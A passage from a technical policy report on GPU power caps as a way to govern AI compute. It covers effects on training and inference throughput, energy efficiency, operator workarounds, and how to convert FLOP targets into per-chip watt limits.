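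A cap on the GPU doesn't lengthen the time a training job spends waiting for the network. If a training step is 75% computing and 25% waiting, a cap that cuts computing speed to 65% slows the whole job to about 71% of its uncapped speed. Benchmarks like the Erlangen one leave out this waiting, so the slowdown they measure is close to the largest to expect. A well-run frontier training job would slow down by nearly that much, because its engineers have removed most of the waiting.

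### Moving power to where it counts

An operator who controls how a power budget is divided can recover part of the speed that a cap takes away. *Lit Silicon* (2025) concerns servers in which some GPUs run hotter than others and fall behind. It calls the faster GPUs leaders and describes three ways to use the power that they waste while they wait:

- Lower the power limits of the leaders only, which saves power and leaves throughput unchanged.
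- Keep the server's total power the same and move some of it from the leaders to the stragglers, which raises throughput.
- Take power from the server's ordinary processors and give it to the GPUs. Language-model training used only 13.5% of the processor cores, so they had some to spare.

The last two would let an operator stay within a regulator's server limit while training faster than the regulator expected. The first would make inspection harder, because several GPUs in the server would have lower limits and the server would draw less power, but the job would lose no compute.

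Colangelo and colleagues simulated 500 mixes of 100 jobs each, with cuts of up to 40% in the GPU power of the whole cluster. When the cluster's manager used predicted indices to take more power from the jobs that could spare it, total throughput at every size of cut was at least as high as when every job took the same percentage cut. With a 30% cut and a realistic mix of jobs, this recovered about 1,500 tokens per second per job, or 63% of the difference between equal cuts and a perfect allocation. The simulation used the same measured curves that had produced the indices, so a live cluster would probably recover less.

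Under a site limit, such a manager would also tend to protect large pre-training runs, even if the operator wasn't trying to evade the rule, because these runs have a lower index than small fine-tuning jobs. Setting the same limit on every GPU prevents both kinds of reallocation.

### Newer chips and larger clusters

Most of these results come from chips of the H100's generation. Blackwell chips have higher power limits, and the share of the limit they use in training varies widely. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested eight-GPU servers at the University of Chicago with two Blackwell models, the B200 (TDP of 1,000 W) and the newer B300 (1,100 W). They measured average power at the default limits, which shows where a cap would start to bind but not how much it would slow the job.

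| Training job | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 93% of TDP (930 W) | 92% of TDP (1,012 W) |
| ResNet-50 | 58% of TDP (580 W) | 46% of TDP (506 W) |

A 700 W limit would heavily restrict the transformer, ViT-Large, but would barely affect ResNet-50, except during brief peaks that the averages hide. Zand and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's low power draw to its many small operations, with idle gaps between them. They could not tell whether the cause was the delay in launching each operation or immature software for the new chip. If it was the software, an update could raise both speed and power, and the limit would then start to slow ResNet-50 too.

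The transformer result is more relevant to language models, which also consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. It suggests that a cap slightly below the TDP would start to slow language-model training on Blackwell, as on the H200, though not by how much. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) varied the power limit on Blackwell cards, but for inference, where a 300 W limit cut throughput to about a third of its level at 400 W.

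The London trial is the closest evidence for clusters larger than 32 GPUs. Its result for the highest-priority jobs is little help in estimating how much a cap slows training, because Conductor was designed to shield those jobs from the cuts.

The Emerald AI runs are weak evidence that training on larger clusters is more sensitive to a cap. Computed from only the 200, 500 and 600 W limits, which were used at every cluster size, the index for pre-training Qwen3-32B was 1.42 or 1.67 on 8 GPUs, 1.47 on 16, and between 1.23 and 1.30 on 32. The 32-GPU runs were the most sensitive, even though larger clusters spend more time communicating, which should make them more tolerant of a cap. The jobs also differed in batch size and passage length, so scale may not be the reason.

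Until someone publishes measurements of training speed at several power caps on thousands of GPUs, a regulator would have to take them on the cluster in question. An hour at each of a few caps would be enough to plot speed against power for one job. The regulator should choose that job, or at least insist on the operator's real training code. An operator who tested an unusually compute-bound program instead would make every cap appear to slow training more than it does, and would end up with a higher cap.

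## How a cap changes energy use, and when it raises total compute

A capped GPU runs more slowly but draws less power, so it may use less energy to finish the same job. An operator who is short of electricity can use the saved power to run more chips, which may raise the site's total compute, while one who is short of chips gains only a lower electricity bill.

### Why energy per token falls and then rises

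Energy per token is power divided by throughput. A watt is one joule per second, so an H100 that draws 700 W while training on 30,271 tokens per second uses 23.1 millijoules (mJ) per token. The table repeats the calculation for the Erlangen measurements of Llama 3 pre-training, assuming that each GPU draws as much power as its limit allows.

| Power limit | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 23.1 mJ | 20.5 mJ |
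| 400 W | 16.1 mJ | 17.9 mJ |
| 200 W | 20.6 mJ | 22.4 mJ |

As the cap drops from 700 to 400 W, power falls faster than speed, so each token takes less energy. But leakage and memory draw power however slowly the chip works, and a slower chip spends longer on each token, so they use more energy per token. Below some cap, this increase is larger than the saving, and total energy per token rises.

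Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *The Joule Point*, describe this with a formula for a GPU's power:

P = P₀ + a · θ^β

Here θ is the speed as a share of full speed, P₀ is the fixed power, and a and β describe how steeply power rises with speed. Dividing P by θ gives a quantity proportional to the energy per unit of work, and it is lowest when

P = P₀ · β / (β − 1)

The idealised 700 W chip has 200 W of fixed power and follows the cube law, so β is 3 and its most efficient cap is 300 W. With that cap, it runs at 58% of full speed and uses 27% less energy for the same work than it would without a cap. With a 210 W cap, it would run at 27% of full speed and use 11% more energy than without a cap.

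The formula fits real chips only roughly, and the cap it predicts can be off by about ten percentage points of TDP. Apartsin and Aperstein therefore also directly measured the cap that minimizes energy use. Across 20 models running inference on an A100 (400 W TDP), the median was 46% of TDP. That cap saved 29% of the energy, but each request took 1.24 times as long.

Energy per token can rise abruptly when the cap drops below the level that minimizes it. In one Blackwell test that served a single request at a time, *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that lowering the cap from 400 to 300 W raised the whole system's energy per token 2.5-fold.

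### The most efficient cap for training

The Erlangen team found that language-model pre-training was most efficient at 400 W on the H100 and 500 W on the H200, or 57% and 71% of TDP. The H200 used only slightly more energy per token at 400 W (17.9 mJ) than at 500 W (17.6 mJ). The best cap also depends on the job. On the H100 it was 400 W for ViT-L/16 but 300 W for ResNet-50 and Stable Diffusion. The team tested caps in 100 W steps, so the true best caps may lie between them. Caps also raised the work done per watt of GPU power, on average, in all 25 training jobs that Colangelo and colleagues measured.

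These figures leave out most of the server. *AI Application Benchmarking* adds only an assumed 100 W for each four-GPU server, and Ujeniya and colleagues count GPU power alone and warn that a limit on the whole node would give different results. The rest of the server effectively adds fixed power, which raises the best cap and shrinks the saving. When Apartsin and Aperstein added 100 to 200 W per GPU to account for the rest of the server, the A100's best cap rose to about 57% of TDP and the saving fell from 29% to between 12% and 18%.

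Locking the clock instead of capping the power produces a similar energy curve. On another NVIDIA GPU, the A10G, Apartsin and Aperstein found that the two methods differed by about 3% in energy per inference at the same power draw. *Characterizing the Impact of GPU Power Management on an Exascale System* (2025) found that frequency limits generally saved more energy than power caps on Frontier, a US supercomputer with AMD GPUs. A regulator who chose clock limits would therefore also leave operators with spare power.

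### Earlier results from MIT

Researchers first studied GPU caps for AI as a way to save energy. McDonald, Li and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on 16 V100 GPUs (*Great Power, Great Responsibility*, 2022). Lowering the power limit from the default 250 W to 150 W made training take 8.5% longer and use 12.3% less energy. In runs on between 2 and 424 GPUs, the same cap saved 13.7% of the energy on average and added 6.8% to the training time. A 100 W cap made training 31.4% longer.

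The BERT job slowed only slightly, partly because it had been running below its power limit. If energy fell to 87.7% of its uncapped level and time rose to 108.5%, average power fell by only 19%, although the limit fell by 40%. The GPUs must therefore have averaged less than about 186 W before the cap. Current language-model training runs much closer to a chip's power limit, so this result is a poor guide to how a 60% cap would affect it.

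McDonald and colleagues also point out that two training runs with the same starting values, data and number of steps end with identical parameters, even if their power caps differ.

The later paper, *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024), covers a 60% cap across an MIT supercomputer. The team compared 19,676 capped jobs with more than 100,000 uncapped ones. The cap reduced the average job's draw by only about 5 to 10 W per GPU, depending on the statistical method. The average draw across all jobs was about 70 W, so most would rarely have reached the cap. Zhao and colleagues warn that users who notice slower jobs may request more GPU jobs to compensate, which could cancel or even reverse the energy saving. An operator under a regulator's cap could similarly install more GPUs.

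### More chips on the same power

Suppose a site has 700 kW for its GPUs. It can run 1,000 H100s at 700 W, which together train on 30.3 million tokens per second at the Erlangen speeds. With a 400 W cap, it can run 1,750 H100s. Each is 18% slower, but together they train on 43.5 million tokens per second, 44% more. With a 200 W cap, each chip keeps only 32% of its speed, but the site could run 3,500 of them and still train on 12% more tokens per second than at 700 W.

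That calculation ignores the rest of the server. With B as the site's power, p as the cap on each GPU, o as the other power per GPU and t(p) as the throughput at that cap, the site's total throughput is:

B · t(p) / (p + o)

Lowering the cap raises total throughput if it reduces each chip's throughput by a smaller percentage than it reduces p + o. In NVIDIA's sample telemetry, the parts of an eight-GPU server other than the GPUs drew 1,669 W, so o was about 209 W per GPU. The table shows the change in total throughput relative to 700 W, with o at zero and at 209 W.

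| GPU power limit | H100, GPU power only | H100, whole server | H200, GPU power only | H200, whole server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 W | +44% | +23% | +14% | −2% |
| 200 W | +12% | −29% | −9% | −42% |

When the whole server's power is counted, a 400 W cap lets an H100 site do about a quarter more work, but an H200 site gains nothing. The H200's best cap is higher, and at 500 W the site would do about 7% more. At 200 W both sites lose compute, because the fans, processors and memory serving each slowed chip still draw power.

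The H100's gain also depends on how much power the operator budgets per chip. The calculation assumes 700 W for every uncapped chip. If an H100 training this model averaged 550 W and the operator budgeted for that average, 700 kW would support 1,272 uncapped chips. Capping the chips at 400 W and filling the budget would add only about 13% to total compute, even ignoring the power used by the rest of the server.

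When total power is fixed, adding GPUs stops helping once each one is at its most efficient cap. Apartsin and Aperstein calculate that 1 MW of GPU power would serve the most inference requests if split among about 5,500 A100s, each drawing around 180 W. That is about 50% more requests than 2,500 uncapped A100s would serve on the same power. Adding more GPUs would reduce the total.

### Berkeley Lab's 1.8-fold claim

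*Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*, a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Ding, Antepara and colleagues, claims a much larger gain. It estimates that caps could raise the throughput of a supercomputer with a fixed power budget 1.8-fold.

Researchers tested seven programs on servers with four A100s. Most were scientific simulations, and one trained a language model with 5 billion parameters. The baseline is an uncapped server with a maximum power of 2,340 W, including 1,600 W for the GPUs. The researchers capped only the GPUs and counted the rest of the server as a constant 740 W. For each program, they chose the cap that gave the most work per watt. The highest of these caps was 250 W per GPU, for the language model.

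The reported averages imply that the caps would raise throughput about 1.35-fold under a fixed power budget, not 1.8-fold. Capped servers kept 85% of their performance and needed 63% of the uncapped power, so the same budget could run about 1.6 times as many servers, each at 85% speed. Even with no slowdown, the gain would be at most about 1.6-fold.

An example in the paper contains a similar mistake. Two servers capped at 1,140 W finish two tasks in twice the time that one uncapped server needs for one task. Ding and colleagues call this a doubling of throughput, but the throughput is unchanged.

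The paper also reports a 2.5-fold gain from planning for the highest power that servers were measured to draw instead of the most they could draw. Part of that gain doesn't depend on caps, because an operator who finds that servers never reach their maximum power can install more of them without slowing any.

### A 150 MW site that caps its own chips

Meta applied this reasoning when it planned a 150 MW data center for GB200 GPUs, as Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. They say that electricity has overtaken chip supply as the main limit on building AI, and that the data center and its chips cost far more than the electricity. So the company chose the cap that would give the most compute from the site, not the one that would save the most energy.

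| | 1,200 W per GPU | 960 W per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that fit | 74,000 | 86,000 |
| Speed of each GPU (H100 = 1) | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Total compute (site full of H100s = 1) | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The lower limit gives the site about 11% more total compute. This estimate includes networking, cooling and support servers, but it comes from simulated pre-training, and Meta didn't build the site both ways to compare. After installing about 83,000 GPUs, Meta measured their actual power draw and raised the limit to 1,020 W, which improved performance by another 2% to 3%.

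NVIDIA now advertises that its DSX MaxLPS design fits up to 40% more GPUs within the same site power. Total compute would rise by less than the number of GPUs, because each GPU would run more slowly.

### When a cap on each chip reduces the total

If the operator can't add chips, any cap that binds reduces total compute. A site with 1,000 H100s that has to cap them at 400 W loses 18% of its pre-training throughput, and it has no additional chips to run with the 300 kW it saves. This would apply if chips were in short supply, or if the same rule fixed how many chips the operator could own.

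An operator who can add chips needs 218 more H100s to restore the original throughput, and these would draw about 87 kW of the 300 kW that the cap freed. The cap then works like a tax, because the operator must buy 22% more chips to do the same work. For most operators the chips would be the main expense. At the prices Apartsin and Aperstein assume, an A100 would have to run for about 43 years before its electricity cost as much as the card.

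If the operator used all of the freed power to run more capped chips, total compute would be higher than before the cap. The operator could always have done this without a cap, by buying more chips and slowing them down voluntarily. But an operator with a fixed power supply who had been running a few chips at full speed would now have both a reason to buy more and the power to run them.

A mild cap may not affect operators who are already short of power. A regulator who limited Meta's GB200s to 1,020 W would change nothing, because Meta already runs them at that limit. To reduce total compute, the regulator has to set the cap below the most efficient level, and the first reductions below that level have little effect because efficiency changes slowly near its peak. On Meta's projections, a site planned for 900 W per GPU would still do 6% more work than one planned for 1,200 W.

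Expansion takes time, however, because the operator has to obtain the chips and find racks, cooling and network equipment for them. Meta's site fell short of its planned 86,000 GPUs partly because its network switches had too few connections. A cap on installed machines would therefore reduce compute at first, and the reduction would shrink as new chips arrived.

### What a limit on site power does instead

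If a site's total power is limited, its total compute can't exceed that limit multiplied by the most work its chips can do per watt, however many chips the operator adds. For H100s with 700 kW of GPU power, the maximum is about 43.5 million tokens per second, and no combination of power cap and number of chips in the Erlangen data exceeds it.

The operator can choose how to use the power, so the first cuts reduce compute by a smaller share than power. Suppose a site with 1,000 uncapped H100s has to reduce its GPU power from 700 kW to 400 kW. The operator can cap every chip at 400 W and keep 82% of the throughput with 57% of the power. If the regulator then halves the limit to 200 kW, the operator gets the most compute by switching off 500 chips and leaving the others at 400 W, which keeps 41% of the original throughput. Capping all 1,000 at 200 W would keep only 32%. Once every chip is at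 its most efficient cap, further cuts reduce compute in proportion to power.

A fixed site limit also allows more compute as chips improve. Meta estimates that 150 MW could run 108,000 H100s at 700 W or 86,000 GB200s at 960 W, and that the GB200s would do 1.9 times as much work in total. To hold compute steady, a regulator would have to lower the site limit with each new generation of chips or restrict which chips the site may use.

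## Why a cap can miss inference

A power cap slows language-model training because training usually draws close to the chip's maximum power. Inference often draws much less, because a GPU generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. The GPU processes the prompt during prefill, then generates the answer one token at a time during decode.

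In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together. It loads each model parameter from memory and uses it on up to thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the loading. Prefill is therefore compute-bound, like training, and a lower core clock slows it almost in proportion.

In decode, the GPU can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one, so it has to load the parameters for every token. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 16 GB. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, so it can load the model at most 300 times a second, which limits a single answer to 300 tokens per second. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, which at that speed comes to 4.8 trillion FLOP/s, about 0.5% of the H200's rated peak. The core clock could therefore fall a long way before arithmetic became the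 bottleneck.

Operators use the chip better by batching, which means loading the parameters once to compute the next token for many requests. With 32 requests in the batch, the same H200 could generate up to 9,600 tokens per second, using about 16% of its peak compute. A large enough batch makes decode compute-bound. *PowerSlider* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the crossover on an A100 at about 156 FLOP per byte loaded. Each request adds roughly 1 FLOP per byte, so the crossover comes at a batch of about 156 requests. The paper's measurements with a 34-billion-parameter model fit this estimate. With batches of up to 128, throughput stopped rising once the clock passed about 810 MHz, 57% of its maximum. With batches of 256 or more, throughput rose almost in proportion to the clock up to the maximum of 1,410 MHz.

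Long answers also raise the load, because the GPU stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, and most models read all of them again at each step.

A GPU that is waiting for memory can still draw substantial power, because moving data takes electricity too. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that small GPUs, including one for laptops, drew about the same average power during prefill and decode. It therefore takes measurement to tell whether decode stays under a given cap.

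### Generation that never reaches the cap

Ma and colleagues measured decode on a single H200 with five models of about 4 billion parameters that differ mainly in how they keep track of earlier tokens. They tested power limits from 280 to 700 W, batches of 1 to 32 requests, and outputs of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens per request.

The GPU drew between 147 and 292 W for single answers of up to 32,000 tokens and for batches with answers of about 1,000 tokens. Throughput changed by less than 3% across the whole range of power limits. One model of the most common design, answering one short request at a time, drew 215 W under a 700 W limit and 211 W when the limit was lowered by 60% to 280 W.

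The cap did take effect when the models generated long outputs in large batches. The conventional models then drew nearly 700 W, and a 280 W limit cut their throughput by up to 44%. One design, which mostly uses a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of a growing cache, kept its speed even under that limit.

These tests probably understate how much power a well-tuned server would draw. Ma and colleagues ran the software in a mode where the GPU pauses until the host processor launches its next operation. At 1,000 output tokens, the GPU was busy less than half the time. Faster modes remove these pauses, which raises the draw towards the cap. The models were also small, and none was a mixture-of-experts model.

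Locking the core clock saved more energy than a cap. In the memory-bound tests, it cut decode energy by up to 32% and reduced throughput by less than 1%. Locking the clock at 780 MHz, 39% of the H200's maximum, was enough for most of the models with short answers. Some of the models lost less than 5% of their throughput even at 390 MHz. A clock lock can lower power draw where a cap can't, which is useful to an operator but not to a regulator who wants to slow generation, because the text comes out almost as fast.

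### The drop below the natural draw

A single request can draw far more power on other hardware. *Where Does the Energy Go?* tested a 27-billion-parameter model split across two Blackwell server cards, each with a maximum power limit of 600 W. The model worked through mathematics problems one at a time, and each card drew about 420 W. It generated about 48 tokens per second under limits of 600, 500 and 400 W, but only about 15 under a 300 W limit.

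Both the higher draw and the sudden drop in throughput make sense for memory-bound work. Each card held about 27 GB of the model and had to read it 48 times a second, or 1.3 terabytes per second, which probably accounts for much of the 420 W. A cap lowers the core clock but not the memory clock. At 400 W, the cores lost a little speed that decode didn't need. At 300 W, throughput fell sharply, presumably because the cores became too slow to use the full memory bandwidth.

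*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* found the same pattern on a B200. A mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters drew about 690 W during decode without a cap. Throughput stayed flat down to a cap of about 430 W and was 36% lower at 350 W. Xenoscube, the company behind the paper, has a commercial power controller, but its result agrees with the university team's Blackwell result.

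A cap slightly below the chip's natural draw barely slows memory-bound decode. Throughput drops sharply only when the cap falls below a threshold. A regulator who lowered the limit gradually could see no effect for hundreds of watts and then lose more than half the throughput in a single 100 W step.

### Full batches lose almost as much as training

The Erlangen center that produced the H200 decode study also tested a busy server and got the opposite result. *AI Application Benchmarking* reports tests of Llama 3 8B with the largest batch that remained stable on each GPU. The table gives each GPU's tokens per second, with the share of full-power throughput in brackets.

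| Power limit | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 2,191 | 2,418 |
| 500 W | 2,028 (93%) | 2,064 (85%) |
| 400 W | 1,833 (84%) | 1,804 (75%) |
| 300 W | 1,473 (67%) | 1,255 (52%) |
| 200 W | 781 (36%) | 572 (24%) |

At 400 W, pre-training the same model kept 82% of its throughput on the H100 and 65% on the H200. Serving therefore lost about as much throughput as pre-training on the H100 and somewhat less on the H200. At 200 W, the H200 lost slightly more throughput in serving than in pre-training. Its serving throughput also fell further than the H100's, as its pre-training throughput had.

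The Erlangen figures combine prefill and decode. Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference*, measured them separately on AMD's MI300X, also with an 8-billion-parameter model. Raising the limit from 400 to 750 W made prefill up to 1.8 times faster and decode 1.3 to 1.5 times faster, though decode gained little above 600 W. Compared with 750 W, a 400 W cap cuts prefill speed by up to 44% and decode speed by 23% to 33%. A server that mostly reads long documents and writes short summaries would therefore lose more speed under a cap than one that writes long answers to short questions.

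### How busy the server is

A server's batch size, and therefore its power draw, depends on how many people are using it. *The 1/W Law* (2026) uses a measured curve in which an H100's draw rises from about 300 W with very few requests in progress to about 600 W with many. A 400 W cap would restrict such a chip only during busier hours.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026) measured the power draw of A100, H100 and H200 GPUs under varying loads. The draw rose with more simultaneous requests, longer prompts and larger models until the GPU reached its limit, after which extra work made requests take longer. When requests came in bursts, the GPUs dropped to idle power in between. The paper's formula predicts average GPU power from the model, the hardware, and the number and length of requests in progress, with a median error of 2.7%. With the operator's request logs, a regulator could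 use a formula like this to estimate how often a cap would actually limit power draw.

A cap can bind and still reduce throughput only slightly if the server has spare capacity. On the Blackwell cards, the 300 W limit slowed a single request 3.1-fold, but the published energy figures imply that it cut throughput by only about a tenth on a server receiving four requests per second, assuming each card drew its full 300 W. That server was producing about 1,160 tokens per second and could reach almost 1,500 at higher request rates. When each step slowed, more requests probably gathered in each batch and made up most of the loss.

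AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs, load a GPU unevenly. In the Blackwell tests, the two cards together drew about 800 W while the model was generating and about 150 W while it waited for a program to finish. On the B200, the decode cap was active 94% to 99% of the time under chat traffic, but only 13% to 24% of the time under agent traffic with more than 32 simultaneous users.

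### What one cap does to training and to inference

On an H200 with a 400 W limit, pre-training keeps 65% of its speed, inference on a fully loaded server keeps 75%, and short answers in small batches keep nearly all of theirs. This roughly suits rules like those in *The Closing Window*, which target training. But the cap slows any work that draws a lot of power, whatever its purpose, so a company serving millions of users with full batches would lose almost as much speed as one training a new model.

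Such a company can reduce the loss if the limit covers a whole server or site. Many operators already run prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer) on separate GPUs. Jiang and colleagues cut the total power for eight GPUs from 6,000 W to 4,800 W, giving 750 W to each of the four prefill GPUs and 450 W to each of the four decode GPUs. The server performed about as well as it had with 6,000 W, although the advantage shrank when the team required faster output. Li and colleagues used a controller that slows each phase by a different amount and lets some users' requests take longer. Ordinary models still met their response-time targets after a 60% cut in the cluster's power. Under heavy load, reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, met 78% of their targets after a 30% cut.

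A power cap is a poor way to enforce a rule that aims to restrict all AI use. It reduces how many requests a busy server can handle, but it may not slow a single copy of a model. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, a short answer generated on its own drew between 150 and 215 W, so even a 200 W limit, the lowest in the Erlangen tests, would hardly have affected it. A regulator who worried that one agent might act too quickly for people to supervise could cap its GPU and still leave it running at full speed. Aguirre's proposed ceiling on how fast a model produces its outputs would need to be enforced some other way.

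But operators couldn't use this gap to serve the public on a large scale. The lone agent on the Blackwell cards used about 63 times as much energy per output token as the fully loaded server. Some of the difference came from waiting for other programs, but much of it came from running without a batch. A cap can therefore limit mass use of AI while still letting a few copies run fast.

### Training that contains inference

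Some training also consists largely of inference, because in reinforcement learning a model has to generate the attempts it learns from. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for a 32-billion-parameter model, generating the attempts took 49% of the time in each training step, or 58% when the attempts included long reasoning.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports energy use for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Generating attempted answers used 87% of the energy in the training stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The H100s that generated these answers drew about 600 W each because they handled many at once, with an average length of more than 10,000 tokens. The H100s that updated the model averaged only 130 to 220 W because they spent about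 three-quarters of their time waiting for new answers.

A 400 W cap would probably slow that run, because it would limit the generating GPUs, which determine the run's speed. The updating GPUs could make up for running more slowly by working through some of the time they now spend waiting.

A mild limit would have much less effect. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, from NVIDIA, describes a run in which 8 H100s generated attempts and 32 updated the model. Lowering their clocks from a peak of 1,980 MHz to 1,500 MHz for generation and 1,200 MHz for the updates cut GPU energy use by 28% and throughput by 0.4%. A regulator who judged a mild cap by its effect on pre-training would overestimate how much it slows this kind of run.

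## Turning a compute target into watts

A regulator who wants to slow a training run has to decide how much compute to allow before setting a power cap in watts. AI rules set limits in FLOP or FLOP/s, and neither converts to watts at a fixed rate. The conversion depends on how many chips the operator has, how much of their peak speed the job reaches, and how much the job slows as the cap falls.

### The procedure

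1. Express the target as a rate. A limit on total compute becomes a rate once it has a time limit: T FLOP in D days is T / (86,400 · D) FLOP/s.
2. Calculate the cluster's uncapped speed, N · F · u. N is the number of chips and F is the peak speed of each. The utilisation u is the share of that peak that the job achieves, which is well below 1 because chips wait for data and for one another.
3. Divide the target rate R by the uncapped speed. The result, s = R / (N · F · u), is the share of its speed that the job may keep.
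4. Run the job at several power limits and find the limit at which it keeps that share of its throughput.
5. Check that the GPU accepts this limit. If it is below the minimum, 200 W on an H100, the operator also has to switch off some chips or lock their clocks.

The regulator can estimate u from the operator's training logs. Training a dense model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, takes 2 (one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, takes about 4. Multiplying this total by the number of parameters and the tokens processed per second gives the FLOP/s that the job achieves.

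This calculation also suggests that a throughput figure in the Erlangen data is mislabelled. *AI Application Benchmarking* gives 30,271 tokens per second for each uncapped H100. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 48 billion FLOP per token, so each chip would have to perform 1,450 trillion FLOP/s, well above its peak of 989 trillion. The figure is probably the total for the server's four GPUs, which would put utilisation at 37% and make the energy per token four times what the per-GPU reading implies. The procedure would not be affected, because it uses only the share of throughput lost under each cap, and that share would stay the same.

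Step 4 needs real measurements. Colangelo and colleagues found that a simple formula, in which throughput is proportional to watts raised to a fixed exponent, fitted their jobs poorly. In their simulations they interpolated between measured points instead. A regulator could do the same, plotting throughput against the power limit rather than the power drawn, since a job may draw less than its limit.

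### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

One example is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until the government revoked the order in January 2025. The cluster size is realistic, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers use.

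Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they achieve about 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table uses the Erlangen pre-training curve for the H100.

| Power limit per GPU | Share of speed kept | Length of the run | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 100% | 29 days | 100,000 |
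| 400 W | 82% | 36 days | 122,000 |
| 200 W | 32% | 91 days | 312,000 |

The lowest limit that the H100 accepts therefore slows this run about threefold, and the operator still ends up with the same model.

Now suppose the regulator wants the run to take at least 60 days. The job can then run at no more than 49% of its full speed, and linear interpolation between the 200 W and 400 W measurements gives a cap of about 267 W. That is probably a little too high, because the vision transformer in the Erlangen tests ran at 70% of its full speed on an H100 capped at 300 W, where a straight line would have predicted 61%. If language-model training behaves the same way, the regulator would need a cap nearer 250 W and should test it first.

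A cap alone cannot meet a target of 120 days, because the job would have to slow to 24% of its speed. The regulator could cap every chip at 200 W and have the operator switch off about 24,000 of them. Leaving about 30,000 chips at 400 W and switching off the rest would give the same compute with less power.

These answers depend on the accuracy of the curve and the utilisation figure. The uncapped run takes 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. If the chips spend a quarter of the uncapped run waiting for the network, which a cap does not slow, the run takes 34 days at 400 W and 76 days at 200 W. Using the wrong chip's curve would cause a larger error. On 100,000 H200s with the same utilisation, a 400 W cap would stretch the run to 45 days instead of 36.

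The procedure helps little when the limit on total compute is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The example cluster performs that many operations in 7 hours without a cap and in 22 hours at 200 W. To keep an operator below 10²⁴ FLOP for a year, the regulator could allow it only about 80 uncapped H100s, or 250 capped at 200 W, so the limit would come almost entirely from the number of chips.

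### Buying the speed back

An operator can make up for a 400 W cap with 22% more H100s, but making up for a 200 W cap takes about three times the original number. Those figures assume that the extra chips work as efficiently as the first 100,000, but clusters usually lose some efficiency as they grow.

The draft agreement prices 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the extra chips would cost roughly $680 million at 400 W and $6.6 billion at 200 W. Few operators would spend $680 million to finish one run six days sooner, but the chips would also speed up every later run. An operator who owns more chips than the run uses could instead move some from less important work.

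A site without spare power could add enough GPUs to offset a 400 W cap but not a 200 W cap. If the rest of the server draws 209 W per GPU, as in NVIDIA's sample telemetry, the original cluster needs 91 MW. The enlarged cluster needs 74 MW at 400 W per GPU and 128 MW at 200 W.

Better software weakens any fixed cap, even if no one adds chips. According to the draft agreement, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, software progress cancels a 400 W cap on H100s in about two months and a 200 W cap in a little over a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

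Hardware progress adds to this. At the speed Meta projected, the roughly 83,000 GB200 GPUs in its data center would finish the example run in about 15 days. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that such trends will erode many compute-governance mechanisms over time by lowering the cost of reaching a given capability.

FLOP thresholds have the same problem, which proposals try to solve by revising the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel do this regularly, using tests of what models can do, and lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. A regulator could lower a power cap in the same way, but going from no cap to 200 W on an H100 offsets only about one year of software progress. After that, offsetting each further year would require switching off about two-thirds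 of the remaining chips.

### Quotas, licences and off-switches

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Several could restrict compute more tightly than a power cap, but most of those do not exist yet.

Cloud companies already routinely suspend customers' accounts or refuse to supply accelerators, which stops a customer's training run without affecting other customers. A regulator who can order a cloud company to cap its GPUs can presumably order a suspension too, so on rented chips a cap is useful only if the regulator wants a partial slowdown. Suspension doesn't work on operators who own their chips, and a suspended customer may move to a provider in another country.

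A FLOP quota, often called a "FLOP cap" in the literature, limits total compute directly and doesn't involve watts. A secure part of the chip counts operations and halts the chip once it reaches its allowance. In the example run each chip performs 10²¹ FLOP, so a lower quota would stop the run early. If the quota applies to each chip, however, the operator can get around it by adding chips, as with a power cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a stronger version in which each chip passes on a signed receipt with its results. Adding up the receipts gives the total compute used to produce the finished model, however many chips took part.

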